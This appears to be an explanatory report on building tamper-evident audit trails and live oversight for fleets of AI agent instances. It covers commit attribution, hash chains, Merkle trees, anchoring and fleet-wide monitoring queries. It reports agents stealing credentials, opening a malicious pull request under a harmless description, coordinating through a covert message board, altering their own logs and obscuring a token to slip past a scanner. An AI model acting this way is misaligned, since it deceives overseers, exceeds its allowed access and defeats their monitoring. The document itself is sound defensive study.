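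The Linux kernel project tried a more specific label and abandoned it within the year. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document originally asked for an `Assisted-by` trailer with the agent's name and model version, as in `Claude:claude-3-opus`. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the tag completely, partly because it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. Pinchart (2026) replied that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools.

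The maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that about 10% of changes in the latest development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried it, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag. It still forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, and makes the human submitter fully responsible for the contribution. The separate request for disclosure remains, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

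This arrangement may suit the kernel, whose maintainers mainly want a person who understands each change and will answer for it, but it wouldn't help an investigator find one instance among many. The kernel's experience also suggests that an audit trail shouldn't depend on labels that contributors add by hand. The harness should write the instance trailers, and the repository should reject any agent's commit that lacks them.

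Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for recording which lines of code came from AI. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the specification's supporters in its own announcement, also titled *Agent Trace* (2026). An Agent Trace record connects ranges of lines to the conversations that produced them. It can include a link to each conversation, the model used, and whether the contributor was human, AI, mixed or unknown.

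To trace a line, an engineer uses blame to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. The engineer has to use the line's number in that commit, which may differ from its current number. For instance, C changed line 80, but B's new line moved it to 81 in the merged file.

Agent Trace has no dedicated field for an instance, and the model and conversation link are optional. The smallest record the specification presents as valid shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. A record can assign part of a conversation's work to a different contributor, such as when one agent hands over to another, but it identifies each contributor only by type and model. A handover between two instances of the same model would therefore not show up in the record. A team can add instance identifiers in the free-form metadata.

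Squashing breaks the lookup, because blame returns `e620` and B's record refers to `b3e9`. Cursor leaves it to whoever implements the specification to handle merges and *rebases*, in which Git recreates commits from a different starting point. An optional fingerprint of each range's text would still match after a squash, but two instances that wrote identical text would have the same fingerprint. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* demonstrates the lookup in Jujutsu, a version control system that gives each change an ID that survives a rebase. However, squashing three changes into one still leaves a single ID.

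The specification is at an early stage, version 0.1.0, and its own schema would reject that number because it accepts only two-part versions such as 1.0. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated it "Assess". Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams that want to trace AI-generated changes, since blame alone doesn't show whether a human or an AI made a change.

### Sixteen instances and one repository

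Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 2026 Anthropic project in which 16 agents worked in parallel for two weeks with little more than Git to coordinate them. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost just under $20,000. There was no orchestrator, and each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the repository, then sent finished work to a shared copy.

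To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. An agent removed its file when it finished, but the repository's history still shows the claim. These files served as a rough record of intent, like the intent entries described earlier, but they covered whole tasks instead of single tool calls.

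The session logs were less well suited to an audit. The launch script named each log after the first six characters of the hash of the commit from which the session started, as in `agent_9f10ab.log`. Several sessions can start from the same commit, and if two of them saved their logs in the same folder, the second log would overwrite the first. Adding the instance identifier to the file name would prevent this.

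Blame would also give an incomplete record of who wrote this project's code. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Blame would show only the last agent to change a repaired line. Carlini also had one agent consolidate duplicate code, and by default blame would list that agent as the writer of lines it had moved from other files. An investigator could find the earlier writers by searching the full history.

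The table compares these practices by what they identify.

| Practice | Product | Model | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Original kernel tag | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kernel tag from July 2026 | No | No | No |
| Agent Trace | Optional | Optional | No, but may link to the conversation |
| Carlini's log names | No | No | No, only the starting commit |

### What Git leaves out

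Git keeps the states that someone chose to commit. It doesn't record the files an instance read, the commands it tried or the approaches it abandoned, unless the instance wrote them down in a committed file. Carlini's agents often did this when stuck on a bug, keeping notes of what had failed. But those notes are the agent's own account and contain only what it chose to record.

Git also doesn't record actions outside the repository. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally run a command that killed every process of a certain kind, including the loop that kept the agent running. The command changed no project files, so there was nothing to commit. Similarly, the repository would contain no trace of C1's deletion of `orders_archive`, even if all four instances had committed every file they touched.

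The author field is free text, so B could also commit work as A. Signing commits with a key unique to each instance makes this much harder. But a signature covers only one exact commit. If the orchestrator rebases or squashes the work, the new commit needs a new signature, normally the orchestrator's.

People with enough permission can rewrite a branch's history by replacing old commits with altered ones. The altered commits get new fingerprints, so someone with an earlier copy can detect the change. But an investigator who has only the rewritten repository may see a consistent history.

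Finally, Git's *revert* command undoes a change by adding a new commit with the opposite edits. This works because the files are under Git's control. If an instance has sent an email, reverting the code that sent it doesn't remove the email from the recipient's inbox. The team can only compensate, for example by sending a correction or restoring a table from a backup. The audit trail should record the compensating action as a separate event linked to the original, because people may have read the email or needed the table in the meantime.

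### A harmful change with a harmless description

A commit message is only its writer's description of a change, and it can be misleading, as the July incident shows. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft *pull request*, a proposal to add code to a project, in a private Hugging Face repository. The commit message was "isolated diagnostics", and the pull request was titled "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI is continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code). The pull request's text described temporary network diagnostics and asked people not to merge it. In another case, an agent labelled a malicious configuration file a "standalone metadata test".

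Accurate author stamps would not have exposed either description as false. A reviewer had to read the code and work out what it would do. Labelling a request as a draft doesn't make it safe, because many repositories automatically run proposed code to test it before anyone decides whether to merge it.

Having another AI agent review the transcript did not reliably solve the problem. Wijk and colleagues used an agent to read the transcript and write up the pull request, but its account did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When they asked a second agent to check, it suggested the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the request. They saw no evidence that either reviewer was deliberately misleading them, but had noticed more generally that the reviewing model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose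 transcript it was reading.

Automatic scans can also miss a disguised change. When a scanner rejected commits that contained a database token, an agent reasoned that it should obscure part of the token to get past the check. The audit trail should therefore keep rejected commits, just as it keeps refused tool calls. It should also store an instance's description of a change separately from the change itself, so that a search for harmful actions doesn't depend on the instance's wording.

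### Saving transcripts and agent state

Several projects try to record what Git leaves out by saving the agent's transcript beside its commits. *Trace* (2026), an open-source tool, indexes full prompts and responses with the commits they produced. *agentdiff*, also open-source, writes a signed record for each commit with the agent's name, the model, line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt. An excerpt takes less space, but only the full transcript could show Maria whether B had any reason to expect A's change.

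*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a common format that links the code an agent produced to a record of how the session produced it. The draft is based on 1,452 agent sessions, which are better evidence than an invented example that the format can represent real work, but they don't show that investigators reach the right answer with it. The evidence for *Trace* and *agentdiff* is mostly their makers' descriptions of what they do.

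Storing agents' transcripts is probably easier than keeping them private. Carlini's agents processed about 2 billion input tokens and produced 140 million output tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that text would take less than 9 gigabytes, very little for a project that cost $20,000. But everyone who copies a repository receives its history. As with stated reasoning, a team should usually keep the text in a separate, restricted store. The commit should then contain only the instance identifier and a fingerprint of the transcript so far.

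*Checkpointing* goes further and saves an instance's context and files at intervals, so someone can return it to an earlier point. *Trace* offers this as a way to recover when an agent goes wrong. An investigator can also use a checkpoint to test what an instance would have done with different information, as in the earlier experiment with and without B's note.

The evidence that checkpoints can undo an agent's work is much weaker when that work affects external systems. The container resets of July 2026 were in effect involuntary returns to a checkpoint, and they left the instances' messages on the board for others to act on. A platform that lets staff rewind an agent should therefore list every external action the agent took between the checkpoint and the rewind, so that staff can see what still needs fixing.

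## Protecting the records from change and loss

Even an audit trail with every necessary field is of little use if someone can rewrite it or a crash destroys the only copy. In the invented incident, an administrator could edit the database log to hide the deletion of `orders_archive`. Cryptography can make such changes visible, but how much it proves depends on who originally wrote the record.

### Who should write the log

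| Writer | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Its own account of its work | Anything the model omits or no longer has in its context |
| The harness | Model replies and the tool calls it carries out | What a script does after the harness starts it |
| A gateway between instances and outside services | Every request that passes through it | Requests that take another route |
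| The receiving service | Requests that arrive, and their effects | Which instance called, if several share a credential |

Instances should not be able to change the log that describes them. An instance can run commands in its container, so it can change a log file stored there. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained altered tool-call records. The program that writes the log should run outside the container, under an account that no instance can use, and should accept new entries without letting anyone edit old ones.

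A log that only the harness writes still depends on the harness to record events accurately. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much this matters. They made aider, a coding harness, omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. They had also given aider a hash chain, a common protection against later changes. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them. A log kept outside the harness exposed the omission or addition in every run.

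Ordinary software faults can have the same effect. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped replies that contained an invalid argument. These faults affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the saved records contained no sign that anything was missing.

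Dai and colleagues placed their outside log at two points that a harness can't avoid: its traffic with the model, and the processes and files in its working environment. Software then compared this log with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a similar test, the best of three AI models that read the records without the outside log noticed about half of the alterations.

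Logging both model traffic and processes catches more changes than logging either alone. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing software test's result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. But the log of processes included the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

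The database is already a second writer for C1's deletion. If the harness's log had no entry for it, comparing the two logs would reveal the gap. Such a comparison is much less conclusive when an account is shared. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with a constructed case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which without another record that identifies the sender.

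Teams will usually have to add the second writer themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Linking records in a hash chain

The fingerprints in earlier sections come from a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each record stores the fingerprint of the record before it.

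A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Give the content of each record a number. To get a record's fingerprint, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the content number, and keep the last two digits. C1's chain, simplified to one record per event, would look like this:

| Record | Content number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 31 | 7 × 0 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
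| 2. Read the note | 52 | 7 × 31 + 52 = 269 | 69 |
| 3. Delete `orders_archive` | 68 | 7 × 69 + 68 = 551 | 51 |
| 4. End | 17 | 7 × 51 + 17 = 374 | 74 |

Suppose someone edits record 3 to show that C1 only read the table, and the edited content has the number 45. The record's fingerprint becomes 28, but record 4 still stores 51 as the fingerprint of the record before it. Removing record 3 also leaves a mismatch, because record 4 would then follow record 2, whose fingerprint is 69.

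A forger who can edit the whole file can get around this by recalculating everything after the change. Record 4 would then store 28 and have the fingerprint 13, and the chain would be consistent again. Only someone who knew that the chain used to end in 74 could detect the change. Cutting off the end is even easier, since deleting records 3 and 4 leaves a valid chain that ends in 69.

A digital signature makes it harder to change the log and recalculate its fingerprints undetected. The program that writes the log signs the latest fingerprint with a private key, so a forger would need that key to sign the new one. But a company that holds its own key can still rewrite the log and sign it again.

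Nian and colleagues rank these protections on a scale. Level 0 has none, level 1 is append-only, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it doesn't cover who wrote the entries or who holds the key, so the 28 falsified aider records would have reached level 2.

### Proving one record without showing the rest

To check one record against the end of a hash chain, an auditor needs every link in between. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For C1's four records, it would look like this:

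```
              root
            /      \
        h12          h34
       /   \        /   \
     h1     h2    h3     h4
   start   read  delete  end
```

Here, `h3` is the fingerprint of the deletion record, `h34` is the fingerprint of `h3` and `h4` together, and the root is the fingerprint of `h12` and `h34` together. Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to check the deletion record. The company supplies the record along with `h4` and `h12`. The auditor computes `h3` from the record, combines it with `h4` to get `h34`, and combines that with `h12`. If the result equals the root, the record was in the tree. The auditor can check this without seeing the other three records.

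This *inclusion proof* needs two hashes for four records, and doubling the number of records adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, an auditor checking a randomly chosen record would need about half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) provides the underlying theory for growing logs. With 80 million events logged, the paper's prototype could prove that a given event was in the log using about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The proofs were larger than the calculation above suggests partly because they included searchable labels. The tree also lets an auditor check that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. The auditor keeps yesterday's root and asks for enough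 hashes to compute both roots from the same tree.

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest, so the method works only if auditors ask for proofs. A log keeper who knows that nobody will check a root can tamper with the records it covers without being caught. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive. Otherwise, the log keeper could maintain a *fork*, meaning two internally consistent histories, and show one to Maria and the other to an outside investigator.

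### Keeping a fingerprint out of the operator's hands

*Anchoring* means placing the latest fingerprint or root where the log's operator cannot change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, keeps a single audit chain on a separate machine from the agents. Its verification tool can tell a missing row from an altered one, but it can detect a rewrite of the whole table only by checking against an outside anchor, such as a copy in locked storage. Even with a separate machine, users of the log must still trust the company that runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run within the same trust domain still depends on its operator.

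Public logs show that anchoring can work on a large scale. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of them. For agents, *NovaFabric* (2026) combines a signature on each session's record with a trusted timestamp and a separate Merkle log for each customer.

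Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a system with all these layers. It links each event to the one before in a hash chain, then builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events. It combines the root of each tree, *M*ₜ, with the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next *R* no longer matches. The system publishes each *R* on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, but keeps the events private.

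The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two, and checked which layers revealed the change:

| Change | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not reveal changes to the final event because no later record stored that event's fingerprint. Detecting a fork required comparing it with the anchored values. These results follow closely from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

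Recording an event with every layer took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At that size, records of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would take about 1.4 gigabytes. Most of the tests used simulated work, and the real agent traces contained only 38 events, but the added time and storage are so small that even a large error would matter little.

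The median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, mentioned earlier, is about 170 times as long because it also includes a network round trip, a risk scan and a policy check. Nian and colleagues report that the slowest 1% of calls took at least 23.1 milliseconds.

The cost of anchoring depends heavily on where the fingerprints are published. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum's main blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Many companies don't need either network. The researchers consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for internal audits. A timestamping service or transparency log may be simpler when both sides already trust the same one. A public blockchain is most useful between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party.

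An intruder can still alter records written since the last anchor and then anchor the false version. Anchoring more often shortens the period of exposure but cannot eliminate it.

### One chain for everyone or one for each instance

If all instances write to a single chain, deleting C1's records would break the links between other instances' records, so it would be hard to remove all of an instance's records unnoticed. But each new record must include the fingerprint of the one before, so instances have to add records one at a time.

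Agent Flight Recorder works this way, with one writer that puts simultaneous calls in a queue. At 48 microseconds per event, it could handle about 20,000 events a second. That would have been more than enough for the eight or nine messages a second in OpenAI's effort. But if 10,000 instances each made one tool call a second, and each call needed an intent entry and an outcome entry, they would produce 20,000 entries a second, about as many as the writer could handle. Preparing and signing each anchor took roughly another 30 milliseconds, so a writer that also anchored every 100 events itself could handle only about 2,900 events a second. If the writer failed, the result would be worse than a delay, because every instance would have to stop or carry on without a record.

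Giving each instance its own chain removes the queue, but then nothing connects the chains. Someone could delete C1's entire chain, and the chains for A, B and C would still pass verification.

Crosby and Wallach suggest a middle course for very busy systems, in which separate logs occasionally incorporate one another's fingerprints, but they left its design and testing to future work. For agents, the platform could do this as follows:

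1. Each instance has its own hash chain, with numbered records.
2. The platform keeps a register, itself a hash chain, of every start and end. An end entry gives the instance's final record number and fingerprint.
3. Every minute, the platform lists the number of records and the latest fingerprint in each chain, including the register. It combines the rows of this joint checkpoint in a Merkle tree and sends the root to an outside party.

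In the invented incident, the checkpoint at 14:07 might look like this. C1's fingerprint comes from the worked chain, and the others are made up.

| Chain | Number of records | Latest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 17 |
| C | 2 | 88 |
| C1 | 3 | 51 |
| Register | 4 | 62 |

Suppose C1 ends at 14:08, and someone later removes its last two records to hide the deletion. The two remaining records still form a valid chain, ending in the fingerprint 69. But the 14:07 checkpoint lists three records and the fingerprint 51 for C1, and the register's end entry lists four records. If the forger changes the checkpoint table to match, the table's root will no longer equal the one held by the outside party.

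Suppose instead that C1's entire chain disappears. The register still shows that C1 started, so an auditor knows to look for its chain. A forger could remove that entry too and recalculate the register, but the result would not match the checkpoint. C's chain would also still show that C had started C1.

Crashes complicate this, because an instance that stops suddenly writes no final record. Under Sharif's format, such a session is "orphaned," and monitoring software should add a closing record marked as a failure. A forger could pass off a shortened chain as the result of a crash, but could hide only records written after the last checkpoint. In this example, if the forger had removed the deletion record between 14:06 and 14:07, the checkpoint would have listed only two records for C1, and an auditor would have needed the database's log to find the loss.

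The register also can't reveal an instance that nobody registered. The platform can prevent most of these cases by giving credentials only to registered instances, so that an unregistered one can't use the database.

The checkpoints need little storage. With 10,000 instances and about 50 bytes per row, each checkpoint would take half a megabyte, and one every minute for 88 hours would take about 2.6 gigabytes. An outside company could check C1's row with a 448-byte proof, without seeing any other instance's row. Signing one root for all the chains also saves processing time. Signatures took 83% of the processing time in Crosby and Wallach's prototype when it signed after every event.

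### Keeping copies and deleting personal data

None of these methods can restore a lost record. If the disk holding the only copy of C1's chain is destroyed, the anchored root shows that records existed but not what they contained. The platform should therefore send each record, as it is written, to at least two stores with different administrators, so that one mistake or stolen password cannot destroy every copy.

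A company sometimes has to delete part of a record, for instance because it contains a customer's personal data. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and keeps it separate from the row that records the decision. The chain covers only the row and a fingerprint of the content, so the company can erase the content and still verify the chain. *aiAuthZ* also adds an entry to record the erasure.

Sharif replaces the whole record with a marker that gives the reason for the deletion. This breaks the link to the next record, so the marker has to include the original fingerprint and the verifier has to accept it. An investigator would know that C1 had made a tool call but not what the call did. A dishonest company could also delete an embarrassing record and claim it did so for privacy. Keeping sensitive content separate from the start is safer.

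### Why an unchanged record may still be false or incomplete

Tamper evidence shows that a record hasn't changed since someone protected it, but not that the record was true at that moment or that the log includes everything that happened. Zhao proves the point about completeness by comparing two possible histories. Suppose Maria's company says that a person approved every deletion by its agents, and the only evidence is a log written by its own harness. In one history, this is true. In the other, C1 also made an unapproved deletion that the harness left out. The log, its signatures and its anchored fingerprints are identical in both, so examining them can't establish that the company is right.

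Disproving a company's statement that every deletion from its database was approved takes less evidence than supporting it. One deletion in the database's log disproves the statement if a complete log of approvals, kept by an independent party, contains no approval for it. To support the statement, an auditor would need evidence that rules out any unapproved deletion, such as a database log that captures every deletion and that the team running the agents cannot edit.

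Two logs under the same administrator are a weak check on each other, since one person could alter both to match. If a company buys access to a model, the provider may keep its own copy of each exchange, which would give the company a more independent record of what the model received and requested. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly.

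## Watching many instances while they run

A well-protected record of C1's deletion would help Maria's company understand the loss, but it could save the table only if a person or program acted on it before the deletion went through at 14:06. Live oversight uses much the same records as a later inquiry, but it needs them sooner, along with a way to stop an instance.

### What live oversight needs from the trail

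A monitor has to work with whatever records have arrived, unlike an investigator, who can wait a week for a missing log. If the harness sent its records in batches at 14:05 and 14:10, a monitor would learn of a deletion at 14:06 four minutes late. The harness should therefore send each record as soon as it writes it. It should also send a regular signal when it has nothing to report, so that staff can tell an idle instance from a broken log.

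Even instant delivery can't prevent a harmful action if the system can't hold that action for review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity without delaying it, from interventions that can block an action. For a deletion, the harness should write the intent entry and hold the call until a check finishes. OpenAI offers such a check in Codex, its coding agent. A second model reviews any call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the July incident, OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

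Staff also need a current register of each instance's run, configuration, machine and credentials. The platform can maintain it from the lifecycle events described earlier. A complete shutdown can be hard, as OpenAI found during its clean-up. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads were shut down for the family of research models behind most of the attack. They later found another version from the same family running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

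The register's parent links provide a map of which instances started which others. To stop C, the platform would use them as follows:

1. Refuse new subagents and new credentials to C and its descendants, so that the tree stops growing.
2. Follow the parent links to list every descendant, which here means only C1.
3. Cancel the credentials of both instances and tell the database to refuse tokens already issued. Otherwise C1's token would work until 14:09.
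4. Save both instances' contexts and files, then stop their containers, including any background scripts.
5. Look for anything they left behind, such as new accounts, scheduled jobs or programs on other machines.
6. Watch the logs for any further action under their identifiers.

Stopping C alone at 14:05 would leave C1 free to delete the table. Stopping B and its descendants wouldn't stop C1 either, because B is not C1's ancestor. If staff learn that B's note is wrong, they need the read records to find the instances that have read it.

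The fifth step can take a lot of work. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. One administrator account, which an agent had created on 19 July, remained for more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the runs.

### What a single transcript leaves out

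Each transcript from the invented incident looks fairly ordinary by itself. A careful reader of C1's transcript might question the thin evidence for deleting the table, but wouldn't learn that A had used it half a minute earlier.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers spread the work across Claude subagents whose individual tasks looked harmless, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. As far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring protocols examine one agent's activity at a time.

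This can happen without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted results for the group. Anderson recounts one of its experiments, in which agents shared a codebase but had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They often escalated to extreme actions, including sabotage. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, so a monitor would have had to compare them to foresee the conflict.

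### Three queries over the whole fleet

A monitor can look for such patterns by querying the records of all running instances together.

| Query | What it finds | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual shared writes | Instances writing where they normally only read | A new but legitimate workflow |
| Many instances touching one resource | A sudden rise in the number of different instances using a file, folder or table | A popular file |
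| Instances citing each other's identifiers | Text that names an instance outside the writer's own team | A copied log or error message |

The first query could have warned OpenAI up to 68 days before the alert of 27 June. Its agents were only supposed to fetch packages from Artifactory, but by OpenAI's account they first wrote a file there on 20 April. The query would need to cover new folders as well as new files, because the July message board consisted of folder names.

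The second query suits the rapid growth of that board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 50 agents joined within a few hours of its first message. But the query has to count instances, not accounts, and allow for planned sharing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A fixed limit of 50 instances would flag that database constantly, so the query should compare the number of instances using each resource with the usual number for that resource.

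For the third query, the monitor needs both the names instances choose and the identifiers the platform issues. Many handles on the July board contained task numbers, so a search for other instances' task numbers would have found some of the messages that named those instances.

A version of the second query would have caught C1's deletion. Suppose each instance has its own credential and the database logs reads. Whenever an instance plans to delete a table, the query looks for other instances that have used it in the last ten minutes:

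```
SELECT d.instance, d.resource, u.instance, u.action, u.time
FROM   intents AS d
JOIN   database_log AS u ON u.resource = d.resource
WHERE  d.action = 'delete_table'
  AND  u.instance <> d.instance
  AND  u.time > d.time - 10 minutes
```

When C1's intent entry arrives at 14:06, the query returns one row:

| Planned by | Table | Also used by | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `C1` | `orders_archive` | `A` | Read | 14:05:30 |

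The harness holds the deletion, and Maria finds out that the table is in use. The time comes from the database, so A's fast clock doesn't matter. With the shared account, the query couldn't have distinguished A's read from one of C1's.

The query would have returned nothing if A had last read the table at 13:00. A longer window would catch more cases like that but also raise more false alarms.

### OpenAI's warning signs

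OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before it connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation involved was ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software flaws.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
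| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An Artifactory outage, then evidence that agents had gained administrator control | Took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
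| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

At the time of the 27 June decision, the network scan may not have looked alarming, because a hacking test might produce one. The message board should have, because separate runs were not supposed to communicate. Agents had obtained administrator access the day before, and two days after the alert they ran their first plugin inside Artifactory. However, stopping that one run might not have prevented the July attack, since the research model had also encountered the message board during training.

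The response to the outage addressed the security flaw but not the agents' habit of communicating with each other. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had started a new board by the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

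Some of the necessary records were missing or too vague. The shared credential, for example, didn't show which instance had left a note. But much of the evidence existed and didn't reach anyone who could act on it. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage still didn't know about it eight days later. OpenAI also had transcripts of agents attacking Hugging Face, but its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not research runs. More logging would not have fixed either problem. Responders needed a rule about whom to tell, and OpenAI needed something to read the transcripts.

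Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The events of 27 June, at least, support Axios' description. Staff investigated the alert that day, found the message board and let the run continue.

### What OpenAI changed

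OpenAI's plan of action addresses both kinds of gap. To collect more evidence, the company is setting a common baseline for monitoring accounts, networks and the software that manages its machines across its research systems. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and setting up tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch.

OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to make sure that someone reads the evidence, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically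 when nobody answers.

This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A new escalation protocol will also define who can order a pause and which behaviours require a response, including unauthorised coordination between runs. Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so the people who file those reports should also be notified.

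OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI made the assessment after learning what to look for. An hour for notification and review would have been fast enough in that case, but far too slow for C1, which deleted the table a minute after reading the note. A system with similar risks therefore also needs to hold dangerous calls for review before they run.

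OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. These would be useful in an emergency, but in Maria's company, stopping agents by type would halt A along with C1. OpenAI's plan doesn't describe a way to stop one instance together with its descendants.

The monitoring system needs protection too. On 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A company should keep such credentials where the instances it monitors can't reach them.

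### AI systems as readers of the logs

Many concurrent instances produce more text than people can read. After finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic widened its search for similar incidents to about 481 million transcripts. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 20,000 years of full-time work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of those scanned, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

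Anthropic had found the fourth incident only by chance. Its original search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A register showing which containers had internet access could have identified those tests without AI judgement. Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the larger search would find an unknown one.

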